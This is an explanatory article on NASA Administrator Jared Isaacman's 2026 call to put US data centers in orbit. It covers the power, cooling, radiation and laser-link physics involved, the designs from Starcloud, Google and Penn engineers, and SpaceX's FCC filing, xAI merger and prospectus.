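# NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman's call to put US data centers in orbit

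## What Isaacman proposed and what an orbital data center is

On 26 August 2026, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman proposed that the United States put its data centers in orbit and run them on sunlight. Data centers are the buildings full of computers that the internet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) depend on. An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries computer chips to train or run AI models. Start-ups had already been promoting the idea since at least 2024, and by the time Isaacman spoke, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX had asked the US government for permission to launch up to a million such satellites.

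Isaacman made the proposal while talking to Vinay Simot, a Washington correspondent for the broadcaster Nexstar. According to Fox News, he wanted to put data centers in orbit and "take advantage of that free fusion reactor that's out there for us", meaning the Sun, so that the country would win the space race "for sure" and the AI race too. The Washington Examiner's *NASA head floats sending data centers to space* (2026) has the same sentence, but with an ellipsis before "space race". The Wisconsin radio station WVBO-FM posted *NASA administrator suggests putting data centers in space* (2026) on its website at 10:29 that night.

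Two foreign summaries of a report in The Hill, a Washington newspaper that Nexstar also owns, add some details. Radikal's *NASA'dan çılgın öneri* (2026), from Turkey, connects the remark to the US debate over how data centers affect power bills and the environment. 凤凰网's *NASA局长力挺太空数据中心* (2026), from China, says the orbiting facilities he has in mind would need tens of thousands of square meters of solar panels. Neither the summaries nor Fox News mention a NASA program, budget or date. On that evidence, Isaacman was giving an opinion, and NASA had no project to put data centers in orbit.

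Isaacman is a billionaire technology executive. He has commanded two private orbital missions led by SpaceX, according to science policy news from AIP (the American Institute of Physics). President Trump nominated him in December 2024, withdrew the nomination in May 2025 after a public feud with Musk, and renominated him that November, according to Mediaite's *Trump's New NASA Boss Says He's 'Gonna Build' a Base*. Isaacman took over the agency the following month.

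### Four claims in one remark

Short as it was, the remark contains several claims that could be true or false independently of one another:

1. Sunlight in orbit is free power.
2. Data centers in orbit would not compete with communities for land, water and grid capacity.
3. Putting them there would help the United States win the space race.
4. It would also help the United States win the AI race.

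The claim about land, water and the grid appears in Fox News's paraphrase but not in Isaacman's quoted words. It fits what he said on a New York Post podcast earlier in August, when he presented orbit as a place for the data centers that nobody wants near home.

The claim about free power is true of the fuel, but sunlight is also free on the ground. Orbit offers more hours of it. Peter Beling, a professor interviewed in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *The AI Race Is Moving to Space*, says that panels in space can work regardless of weather or pollution, which limit solar power on the ground. The expense is in the equipment that collects the light and the rocket that launches it, so free sunlight doesn't settle whether a kilowatt-hour in orbit costs more or less than one from the grid.

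Isaacman said in a July interview that the United States was in a space race with China, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Unlike the 1960s race to the Moon, the AI race has no agreed finish line. Beling describes two schools of thought. One would count the race as won when everyone in the world relies on open-source American models. The other wants the best models and has no interest in giving them away. An orbital data center could matter under either definition, but only if it supplied computing power that the United States could not get as fast or as cheaply on the ground.

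Beling also suggests that the two races might be connected, because data centers in space would require moving millions of tons of cargo into orbit. Beling expects whoever has the lowest launch costs to be able to do the most there, and sees only SpaceX, its American rival Blue Origin, and China as contenders.

### What a data center does and why AI needs so much electricity

The Intercept's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Talking About Putting Data Centers in Space?* (2026) describes data centers as giant warehouses for computer chips. To run, the chips need power lines and transformers, cooling machinery, and cables that connect them to one another and to the outside world.

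For AI the chips do two kinds of work. Training builds a model from data. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both come down to enormous amounts of multiplication and addition. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and to produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) the chips perform about two operations for every parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, because the chips must run the model, measure its error and then work backwards to adjust the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is

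6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training and draws about 700 watts. Ten thousand of them would finish the training run in roughly 17 days, drawing 7 megawatts throughout, not counting cooling, networking and other server parts. The largest models take many times more. Inference uses little energy per request, but millions of requests arrive continuously.

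The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers, which handle ordinary internet business as well as AI, to roughly double their power use to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade, according to a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts. Beling says space is attracting interest because demand for AI data centers is growing much faster than anyone can add energy capacity on the ground. Beling expects the pressure to continue because each useful new application of AI creates demand for more of it.

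Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. On the ground, fans and pumps carry the heat away, and many data centers evaporate water to get rid of it. A big data center needs a large site, a strong grid connection and often a lot of water, usually near people who have other uses for the land, power and water.

### Low Earth orbit and the dawn-dusk orbit

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. Nearly all the proposed satellites would fly there, and SpaceX's application covers heights from 500 to 2,000 kilometers. This region is the cheapest part of space to reach, and a signal from the ground takes only a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite overhead.

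A solar-powered data center in low orbit, at 500 kilometers, circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. In an ordinary orbit, it can spend up to 36 of those minutes in the Earth's shadow. It then has to either carry batteries heavy enough to keep its chips running or let the chips stop about fifteen times a day.

A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. A satellite in one flies roughly along the line where day meets night, passing near both poles, with the Sun always off to one side. The orbit gets its name because the local time directly below the satellite is always near sunrise or sunset.

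A satellite can stay on that line because the Earth bulges at the equator. If the planet were perfectly round, the orbit would hold its orientation in space as the planet moved around the Sun, and after three months the satellite would be passing over places where it was noon or midnight. The pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. If the orbit misses the poles by the right angle (7 or 8 degrees at heights of 500 to 600 kilometers), the plane turns just under one degree a day, or a full turn in a year, so the orbit keeps pace with the Sun.

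At those heights the satellite is in constant sunlight except for a few months of the year, when it passes through the Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes on each orbit.

### The parts of an orbital data center

The training run above, with its 10,000 chips and 7 megawatts, gives a sense of the sizes involved.

The solar array supplies the power. Above the atmosphere, each square meter facing the Sun receives about 1.36 kilowatts. Good spacecraft solar cells turn some 30 percent of that into electricity, or about 0.4 kilowatts, so 7 megawatts would take around 17,000 square meters of panels. Isaacman's figure of tens of thousands of square meters is about right for a facility of this size, which is modest by AI companies' standards.

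No company proposes to fly all of that as one object in the near future. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would carry computers that draw up to 175 kilowatts on average, enough for about 250 chips that each use as much power as an H100. The example would need 40 such satellites. A large orbital data center is therefore likely to be a fleet of satellites, which a company would enlarge by launching more.

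The chips could be much the same as those on the ground, but they would operate in harsher conditions. Beling explains that cosmic rays, from which the Earth's magnetic field protects us, can disrupt a computation or change a value stored in memory. Operators would have to shield the chips or design the system to catch such errors and keep running. If a chip failed permanently, there would be no technician on site to replace it.

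An orbital data center must also shed its heat in a vacuum, which insulates it like the gap in the wall of a thermos flask. There is no outside air or water to carry the heat away. Unless it throws material overboard, a satellite can lose heat continuously only by giving it off as infrared light. It does this through radiators, large panels warmed by a circulating fluid. In the example, the radiators would have to shed the full 7 megawatts for as long as the chips ran. Lauren Tokos of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counts the cooling of large data centers in space among the idea's open questions. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, also points out that SpaceX relied on the prospect of such facilities when it sold shares to the public.

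Laser links connect the satellites in the fleet, taking the place of the cables in a building. They are beams of light that carry data between satellites or between a satellite and the ground. Training requires better links than inference does. During training, all 10,000 chips keep exchanging their adjustments to the same model, so a slow link between two satellites can leave the rest waiting. During inference, if the whole model fits on one satellite, that satellite can process a request by itself and needs a link only to receive the request and return the answer.

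### New satellites, with the old buildings left where they are

Isaacman spoke of taking "our data centers" and putting them in orbit, and Fox News introduced his idea as a proposal to move them. No company plans to launch existing data centers. Their servers depend on air or piped water for cooling and on staff for repairs, and they would not last long in a vacuum. SpaceX says it is building a factory in Texas, where it intends to make thousands of AI1 satellites, starting as early as late 2027. The satellites would add to the computing power that already exists on the ground.

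This limits what the proposal can do for people who live near a data center today. Orbit could at most take over some of the growth, and the growth is very large. If global consumption doubles to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours, the increase alone equals about 57 gigawatts of steady demand. Meeting all of it from space would take some 330,000 satellites of AI1's size. (The true number would be lower, since the forecast includes the cooling equipment of buildings on the ground, but it would still be in the hundreds of thousands.)

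Researchers who follow the field did not expect this so soon. Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon University, who specializes in putting computers on satellites, told WYSU in April that Musk's timeline was optimistic. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that orbital data centers were unlikely to displace the huge AI facilities being built on Earth anytime soon. It quoted Kathleen Curlee, who studies the US space economy at Georgetown University and doubted even the industry's dates of 2030 and 2035.

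## 2024 and 2025: the first designs and tests

Satellites were running small AI programs before anyone designed a data center for orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists some of their uses, such as detecting clouds in images, analyzing the satellite's own readings and planning its tasks. These programs support the spacecraft that carry them, while the orbital data centers Isaacman has in mind would mostly do work sent up from the ground and would need far more power.

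### A station four kilometers wide

In September 2024 the start-up Lumen Orbit, which renamed itself Starcloud the next year, published a design for an orbital data center. *Why we should train AI in space*, by the company's founders, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024), described a station with 5 gigawatts of computing power, fifty times the figure it gave for a large data center of the time.

Most of the station would be solar panels, in a square about 4 kilometers on each side, though the cell efficiency and spacing that the founders assume give a side closer to 4.3 kilometers. Containers of chips would dock along a central spine. Each container would hold about 300 racks, draw roughly 40 megawatts and fill a rocket able to lift 100 tons. The founders thought fewer than 100 launches could carry the computers, and about as many more could carry the panels and radiators. At 40 megawatts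 per launch, the computers alone would take 125 launches, so the founders were counting on denser chips.

The founders wanted the station to be this big so they could train AI models on it. They expected the largest models to need several gigawatts from 2027, and GPT-6 to need 5. The containers had to sit within a few hundred meters of one another to keep the links between chips fast. Training data could go up by laser or on small shuttles carrying petabytes at a time.

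OpenAI released GPT-6 in 2026 without such a station, and Starcloud has put the plan aside. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, said in an interview in *Starcloud's path to 88,000 computing satellites* (Foust, 2026) that the company would not train models in space "anytime soon" because that would require docking together a large structure. Starcloud now aims to run inference, which separate satellites can do.

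The cost argument has lasted longer than the station. The founders compared one 40-megawatt cluster in orbit with one on the ground, each running for ten years:

| Cost over ten years | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million | $2 million (solar array) |
| Launch | none | $5 million |
| Cooling | $7 million | no figure |
| Backup power | $20 million | none |
| Radiation shielding | none | $1.2 million |
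| Building or satellite body, and all other hardware | taken as equal | taken as equal |
| Total of the priced items | $167 million | $8.2 million |

Most of the cost on the ground is electricity, calculated as 40,000 kilowatts for 10 years (87,600 hours) at 4 cents a kilowatt-hour. The founders have good reason to say that a solar panel collects more energy in orbit. A typical US solar farm delivers 24 percent of its peak output over a year, while panels in a dawn-dusk orbit would deliver more than 95 percent. Their peak output would also be about 40 percent higher because no air dims the light. Together, these differences mean the same panel would produce over five times as much energy in orbit.

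The orbital costs are much less reliable. The table includes only one launch, although the founders write that the computers would fill one rocket and the panels and radiators would need about one more. The missing $5 million matters much less than the assumed price per launch. For 100 tons, $5 million is $50 a kilogram (the founders write $30). The going rate on SpaceX's Falcon 9 is about $3,600 a kilogram, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's own project. At that rate, the two launches would cost $720 million, more than four times the total cost on the ground. Even if everything else in the table is right, orbit stops being cheaper once launch costs more than about $800 a kilogram.

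Some of the hardware cost estimates also look too low. The founders assume that solar cells cost 3 cents a watt, the price of silicon cells mass-produced for use on the ground, but their design calls for cells less than 25 micrometers thick that fold up for launch. They give no cost for the radiators, though a 40-megawatt cluster would need about 63,000 square meters of them, based on the founders' own figure of 633 watts shed per square meter.

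Starcloud continued to make the claim in a milder form. Shortly before Starcloud's first launch, NVIDIA's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space* reported the startup's projection that energy in orbit would cost a tenth as much as on land, including launch. Johnston was later more cautious in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, saying that space-based data centers were generally more expensive today, largely because of launch. He also gave the satellites a useful life of about five years, whereas the white paper had spread its costs over ten.

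The founders also claimed an environmental benefit, citing ASCEND, a European Commission feasibility study. Christophe Valorge, chief technology officer of the aerospace company Thales Alenia Space, said the results confirmed that data centers in space were the "more eco-friendly solution". Other researchers disagree. Andreas Schmidt, a computer scientist at Saarland University who co-wrote a paper on the subject, told Scientific American that most of the extra emissions come from rocket stages and hardware burning up on re-entry.

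### Starcloud-1: one H100 in orbit

Starcloud's first satellite, Starcloud-1, launched on 2 November 2025 on a Falcon 9 that also carried other customers' payloads. It weighs 60 kilograms and is about the size of a small fridge. It carried the first Nvidia H100 in space, and Nvidia expected it to offer 100 times more GPU computing than any earlier spacecraft. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) Johnston told McKinsey that the satellite had five GPUs. One of them, an Nvidia A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*.

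The satellite's power is less certain. Johnston described it to McKinsey as a roughly one-kilowatt machine. But Payload, a space-industry news site, reports that its successor should generate 100 times as much power, and Johnston puts the successor at 8 to 10 kilowatts. Together, those figures imply that Starcloud-1 generates about 100 watts, though an H100 alone can draw 700. The one-kilowatt and 100-watt figures could both be right if the panels slowly charge a battery and the chips run in bursts.

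In December Starcloud announced that its satellite had run one language model and trained another. The satellite ran Gemma, which Google had already trained on the ground and released for anyone to use. On its website, Starcloud calls Gemma "a version of Gemini", Google's flagship model. The satellite trained NanoGPT, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, on the complete works of Shakespeare. The trained model's output included the line "They can it like you from me speak", according to GeekWire.

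The first language model trained in space needed very little computation. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so even a model with 100 million parameters would need only about two seconds on an H100 at full speed for each pass through Shakespeare. The test showed that an advanced commercial chip could survive a launch and compute correctly in orbit. It couldn't show whether the hard part, training one model across thousands of chips on separate satellites, is possible.

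Starcloud-1 also did not test the dawn-dusk orbit that the white paper relies on. That orbit is near-polar, but sonik.space's tracking page, *STARCLOUD-1*, lists the satellite about 500 kilometers up in an orbit tilted 45.4 degrees to the equator. The satellite therefore keeps crossing the Earth's shadow, and its radiators have not had to shed the heat of chips running around the clock. Ground stations were still picking up its signals in November 2026.

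Johnston told McKinsey that "calling it a data center is a stretch". Its first commercial job was to process images for Capella Space, a company with radar satellites. Johnston estimates that radar imaging produces about 10 gigabytes a second, and sending all of that down by radio can take days. A computer in orbit can pick out the useful data and send only that. This is an advantage because the data starts out in space, but most requests to AI models come from people on the ground.

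Starcloud is not alone in running language models up there. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*

### Project Suncatcher: 81 satellites in a two-kilometer cluster

Google published its own design, Project Suncatcher, the same month. In it, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the approach in Starcloud's white paper. They argue that a structure bigger than any rocket would need people or robots to assemble it in space, would have more trouble dodging debris, and would carry extra weight to hold itself together. They propose many smaller satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit, carrying Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, its in-house AI chips) and connected only by laser links. They leave open how many chips each satellite would hold.

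The first difficulty is linking the satellites. In Google's data centers on the ground, each chip exchanges hundreds of gigabits a second with its neighbors. The laser links satellite makers can buy today carry between 1 and 100 gigabits a second in total. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that satellites working as one data center would need around 10 terabits a second per link, at least 100 times as much.

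Equipment that can do this already exists in ordinary data centers. It sends many slightly different colors of infrared light in one beam, each carrying its own stream of data. With 24 colors at 400 gigabits a second each, the beam carries 9.6 terabits a second. But the receiver needs about 240 microwatts of light in total, much more than a normal satellite link delivers. A 5-watt laser sent through a 10-centimeter telescope delivers at most 1.6 microwatts to a satellite 5,000 kilometers away, because the beam spreads out.

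Moving the satellites closer together solves this. The light received is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, so receiving 150 times more light requires a gap about 12 times shorter, or roughly 400 kilometers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues chose about 300 kilometers.

They want neighbors only 100 to 200 meters apart because a beam spreads so little over short distances that several can run side by side without blurring together. Four separate beams fit into the space of one 10-centimeter telescope at 1.25 kilometers, and 16 fit at 320 meters. Sixteen beams of 9.6 terabits a second each would carry about 150 terabits a second.

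The team built a small version on a laboratory bench from off-the-shelf parts, and it sent 800 gigabits a second each way through open air. That is between a twelfth and a sixth of the target, depending on whether the target counts both directions. The light crossed a short, fixed path, so the test didn't involve aiming at a moving satellite. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a later design that joins its chips with copper along one long panel, treats Google's result as confirming such links at kilometer distances. The bench test didn't show that, and the case for longer distances rests on calculations using well-understood optics.

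### How the cluster would stay together

The example in the paper has 81 satellites flying within 1 kilometer of a central one, at a height of 650 kilometers. Their orbits would mostly keep them from drifting apart or colliding, so they would not need constant steering.

Two satellites whose orbits have the same long diameter take the same time to circle the Earth, even if one orbit is a circle and the other is slightly oval. The satellite on the oval orbit moves ahead when it is low and falls behind when it is high, and after one lap it returns to its starting position relative to the other. Seen from the center of the cluster, it traces a small ellipse, twice as long in the direction of travel as it is tall. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues designed a cluster in which every satellite follows such a path. The cluster stretches and turns as it goes, but the satellites keep the same neighbors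 without firing their engines.

That would be exactly true if the Earth were a perfect sphere with no air above it. The Earth's bulge, which keeps a dawn-dusk orbit facing the Sun, also slowly pulls the cluster out of shape. The team cut this drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center by slightly adjusting the proportions of the ellipses. A satellite's thrusters could correct that with little fuel. Thin air at that height could also slow some satellites more than others, and the team expects to need a flight-control system, partly based on machine learning, to correct for such effects.

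All of this comes from equations and simulation, and the paper acknowledges that the cluster would be larger and much tighter than any formation flown so far. No part of the design had flown before Google's test flight in autumn 2026. Other researchers have still adopted the arrangement. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) assigns the heavy computing to formation-flying clusters in dawn-dusk orbit and uses ordinary free-flying satellites to carry traffic to and from users.

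### What radiation did to Google's chips

Radiation causes the sudden errors that Beling described, and it also gradually wears a chip out as charge builds up inside. To measure both effects, Google's team ran a Trillium TPU and its host server in a proton beam from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis.

The wear was manageable. The team estimates that a chip behind about 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year in the planned orbit, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the most the team gave any one chip, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose.

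Sudden errors are a bigger concern. The chip produced a wrong result without warning about once every 17 rad, which means around nine such errors a year at 150 rad a year. A chip running inference at one request a second would get about one in 3 million wrong, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable.

Training is more vulnerable, because one chip's error can spread to the others. If the 10,000 chips in the earlier 17-day training example made errors at this rate, they would produce about 240 silent errors a day, or about 4,000 over the run. About every 15 minutes, memory somewhere in the fleet would also have an error that the hardware could detect but not correct. In the tests, each of those errors stopped the program. Many silent errors would probably do no harm, and engineers on the ground also have to cope with such faults, but the team leaves open how the errors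 would affect training.

The beam also contained only protons, while chips in orbit are hit by heavier particles too. According to Foust, Starcloud has tested its chips with protons in Knoxville and heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave cooling, repairs and fast links to the ground for later work. The simplest solution they offer for broken chips is to launch spares. Their economic case depends on launch prices falling to about $200 a kilogram.

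### A chain of computers hanging in orbit

In December 2025, Bargatin, Jin and two other engineers at the University of Pennsylvania proposed connecting the computers with tethers, in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*. They object to large rigid stations because beams that must not buckle are heavy, and to swarms because ground controllers might be unable to keep millions of separate spacecraft from hitting other satellites and debris.

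Their design is a vertical chain of small computers, or nodes, spaced about 5 meters apart. Gravity pulls slightly harder on the bottom of the chain, while the top, which circles the Earth on a wider path, tends to fly outward. Together, these effects keep the chain taut and upright without an engine. Cords can withstand this constant pull with much less material than a rigid frame would need.

Each node has its own chips, a radiator and two round solar panels, each 3 meters across, that together generate about 2 kilowatts. A thousand nodes make a 2-megawatt data center roughly 5 kilometers long. The largest version, at 20 megawatts, would need 10,000 nodes and be about 50 kilometers long. The longest flown tether that Bargatin and colleagues cite was 31.7 kilometers.

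The panels form a shallow V, so when a node twists away from the Sun, the pressure of sunlight turns it back. The team simulated a 0.1-gram meteoroid striking the rim of a panel at 11 kilometers a second. The jolt spread along the chain within an hour or two, and in a chain of 1,001 nodes no panel ended up more than about 0.05 degrees out of line. Three parallel tethers join each pair of nodes in case an impact cuts one. If debris cut all three, an engine at each end could bring down the two halves.

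Bargatin and colleagues restrict the design to inference because they consider the links that training needs impractical in orbit for now. They assume a model takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a single node. Ten gigabytes is enough for a model with 5 to 10 billion parameters, but one with 100 billion would need at least ten times the space.

The chain would also fly at 1,600 kilometers, high enough to stay out of the Earth's shadow all year but in much stronger radiation. The team estimates that even behind 20 millimeters of water and aluminum, the dose would be about 1,000 rad a year, nearly seven times Google's figure. The team is reassured by Google's finding that whole AI programs kept running up to 15,000 rad. But the memory in Google's chips began to falter at 2,000 rad, a dose a node would reach two years into its planned five.

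The weight estimate is also optimistic. The solar panels and radiator take up about 7 of the 10 kilograms allotted to each node, leaving 3 for nearly everything else, including the processors.

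## January to July 2026: SpaceX and its rivals file their plans

The designs of 2024 and 2025 all depended on cheap launches, which most of the designers would have to buy from someone else. In January 2026 SpaceX, the most likely seller, applied for permission to fly up to one million data center satellites of its own. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the radio frequencies commercial satellites use. SpaceX already ran the world's largest constellation, the roughly 9,600 satellites of its Starlink internet service.

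SpaceX filed the application on 30 January, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), although the file number contains the date 8 January. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) puts the application in February, possibly because the FCC accepted it for review on 4 February.

### A million satellites and no deadline

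The application covers satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Some would fly in sun-synchronous orbits, which include the dawn-dusk orbit, and others in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator. They would send data by laser to one another and to Starlink, which would carry it to the ground. They would use radio only as a backup.

SpaceX argued that the system would be cheaper and less harmful to the environment than data centers on land because it would need no cooling water and less battery storage, Fortune reported. The company also called the constellation a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the entire output of its star. Musk wrote on X, "I thought we'd start small and work our way up." A million of the satellites SpaceX later designed would run on about 120 gigawatts, and the Sun puts out about 3 quadrillion times as much.

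SpaceX's plan allows for up to one million satellites, but the company asked the FCC not to require it to launch that many. FCC rules normally give an operator six years to launch half of its constellation and nine to launch the rest, and require it to post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX sought an exemption from both rules. Launching half a million satellites in six years would mean launching about 1,600 a week. SpaceX's factory in Redmond, Washington, makes roughly 70 Starlink satellites a week, according to Universe Today.

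The legal argument for the exemption is that the deadlines exist to stop companies from hoarding frequencies, and a system that uses radio only as a backup and claims no protection from other users' signals doesn't hoard them. That is reasonable for radio, but it doesn't settle whether so many satellites would crowd others out of the orbits.

Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat petitioned against the application. SpaceX responded on 16 March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). SpaceX accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the plan both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition. It also mocked Amazon for falling behind on the launch deadlines for Amazon's own constellation, though SpaceX was asking the FCC to waive the same kind of deadlines.

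The reply includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites in four groups. The gaps in the last column follow from the number of satellites SpaceX puts in each orbit.

| Height | Tilt to the equator | Satellites | Gap between neighbors in an orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | about 30° | 249,750 | 134 km |
| 707–744 km | 97–98° (sun-synchronous) | 244,882 | 4 km |
| 946–978 km | about 30° | 249,750 | 138 km |
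| 967–1,002 km | 99° (sun-synchronous) | 253,858 | 4 km |

Half of these satellites would not have constant sunlight. At these heights, a satellite with a 30-degree inclination enters the Earth's shadow on every orbit and can stay there for about 35 minutes out of 100. Musk's statement a few days after the filing that "It's always sunny in space!" applies to the other half at most.

The gaps between satellites also suggest a fleet meant for inference much more than for training a single large model. Even the closest neighbors would be 4 kilometers apart, at least 20 times farther than in Google's Suncatcher cluster. In its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, filed with the application, SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would not deliberately operate close to other spacecraft.

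### The merger with xAI and Musk's arithmetic

On 2 February, three days after the filing, SpaceX took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. The merger gave SpaceX an in-house customer for computing in orbit. It also combined a loss-making business with a profitable one. In 2025 the AI segment lost $6.4 billion from operations, while the segment containing Starlink earned $4.4 billion.

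Musk announced the deal in a signed statement on SpaceX's website, and used it to argue for orbital data centers. The central calculation, which Telecompetitor also reported, is short:

1,000,000 tons launched a year × 100 kilowatts per ton = 100 gigawatts of new computing power a year.

Musk added that this capacity would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs" and that there was a path to eventually launching 1 terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year from Earth. He estimated that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing power.

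van Berkel quotes these sentences and dates them to October 2025. The reference given for them, however, is SpaceX's page "xAI joins SpaceX", the merger announcement of February 2026. The difference matters for the forecast. Counting from the announcement, Musk's two to three years end between February 2028 and February 2029, four months later than they would if Musk had written the sentences in October.

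The multiplication is correct, so the forecast depends on its two inputs, 100 kilowatts per ton and a million tons a year. Engineers have since tested the first figure. The second depends on how much SpaceX's rockets can launch. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put about 7,400 tons into orbit in its entire history, according to its own records, and Musk's plan calls for 135 times that amount every year.

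SpaceX would launch the data centers on Starship, which it designed to be fully reusable. In the merger statement, Musk imagined a launch every hour carrying 200 tons, or about 1.75 million tons a year. In an interview that Fortune covered the same week, he spoke of about 10,000 launches a year. These would carry a million tons if each flight lifted 100 tons, the load SpaceX designed the current version to carry. Musk thought 20 to 30 Starships could manage this, which means each would have to fly about once a day. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025, a company record. Its most-used Falcon 9 booster had flown 34 times in total.

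Musk's plan would still require replacing worn-out satellites, despite the promise of no maintenance. Satellites in low orbit typically last about five years, as van Berkel notes. If SpaceX did launch 100 gigawatts a year, its fleet would stop growing at about 500 gigawatts, because each year's launches would then only replace worn-out satellites.

It is also unclear who would buy so much. Van Berkel notes that in a McKinsey forecast of data center construction, the new capacity expected in 2030 for AI training and for inference is well below 100 gigawatts each.

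### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX planned to raise the money for all this by selling shares to the public. Its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, became public in May. An updated version, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 1 June.

In it, SpaceX presents orbital computing as the answer to a shortage of electricity. US generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023, and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast. SpaceX says solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. That is close to Starcloud's estimate, and SpaceX lists an article by Starcloud's Philip Johnston among its sources of market data.

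SpaceX calls orbital computing "an incredibly difficult technical challenge" and believes no other company can do it on a large scale any time soon. It cites its experience with Starlink satellites, which it already mass-produces, connects by laser and steers around possible collisions. It regards a computing satellite as the next version of the same machine. To supply the chips, it plans a factory project called Terafab with the chipmaker Intel and Tesla, Musk's car company. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no schedule or budget for any particular plant.

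SpaceX had experience from Starlink that no rival could match, but it was much more relevant to the satellites than to the computing. Starlink satellites relay data, and SpaceX had not yet shown that it could keep a full rack of AI chips powered and cool in orbit.

SpaceX's prospectus also describes how quickly the company can build on the ground, which weakens its argument that AI needs orbit for speed. The first cluster at Colossus, its Memphis data center, took 122 days to build inside an old factory, and the first at Colossus II took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with about two years for a new 100-megawatt site elsewhere in the industry. Together the two facilities provide about 1 gigawatt.

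SpaceX's computing business is on the ground for now. In May the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, after a lower initial rate, for access to about 325,000 Nvidia chips. That would be $15 billion over a full year, four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The agreement runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

### The risks in the prospectus

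The prospectus's warnings are much blunter than Musk's statements. It says that many of SpaceX's plans, including orbital computing, involve "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist" and may never become commercially viable. It also says that the date for reaching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported similar warnings in April, before the prospectus was public.

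Most of the other risks depend on Starship. If it arrives late, flies too rarely or proves hard to reuse, the computing satellites will be late too. Starship had made 12 test flights by the end of May 2026, and SpaceX expected it to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year. The company also warns about shortages of AI chips, damage from the space environment, collisions, and licensing delays.

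US law requires companies to list their risks, and Reuters points out that the list also protects them from later lawsuits. A cautious lawyer would write much the same about any new technology, so it would be a mistake to read these passages as a confession. But van Berkel goes too far in treating the warning about 100 gigawatts as a doubt about the timetable alone, because just before it SpaceX warns that the projects may fail commercially.

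The warnings are also hard to reconcile with SpaceX's advertising. On the website for the constellation, SpaceX's *Starmind*, the company says its AI satellites use "proven technology". That is true of many of the parts, which come from Starlink, but nobody has proved that the complete satellite works or that it can compete on price.

### AI1: one rack of chips per satellite

SpaceX's designs changed quickly. In April, Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk had recently unveiled AI Sat Mini, a satellite with solar arrays about 180 meters across. On 8 June, a few days before its shares were due to start trading, SpaceX posted a video of a much smaller satellite called AI1.

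AI1 would stand 20 meters tall and measure 70 meters from tip to tip with its panels open. Its computers would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, Quartz (2026) reported, and SpaceX still listed the same figures on its website in August. Good spacecraft solar cells could supply 150 kilowatts from about 375 square meters, the area of a strip 70 meters long and just over 5 meters wide.

Each satellite would have far less computing capacity than a large data center on the ground, which has thousands of racks. Musk compared a satellite to a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws 140 kilowatts, according to TechSpot (2026). If each satellite supplied 120 kilowatts, the 7-megawatt training run with 10,000 chips would need about 58 of them, compared with 40 if each could supply 175 kilowatts. Covering the expected growth in the world's data centers would take about 475,000 satellites.

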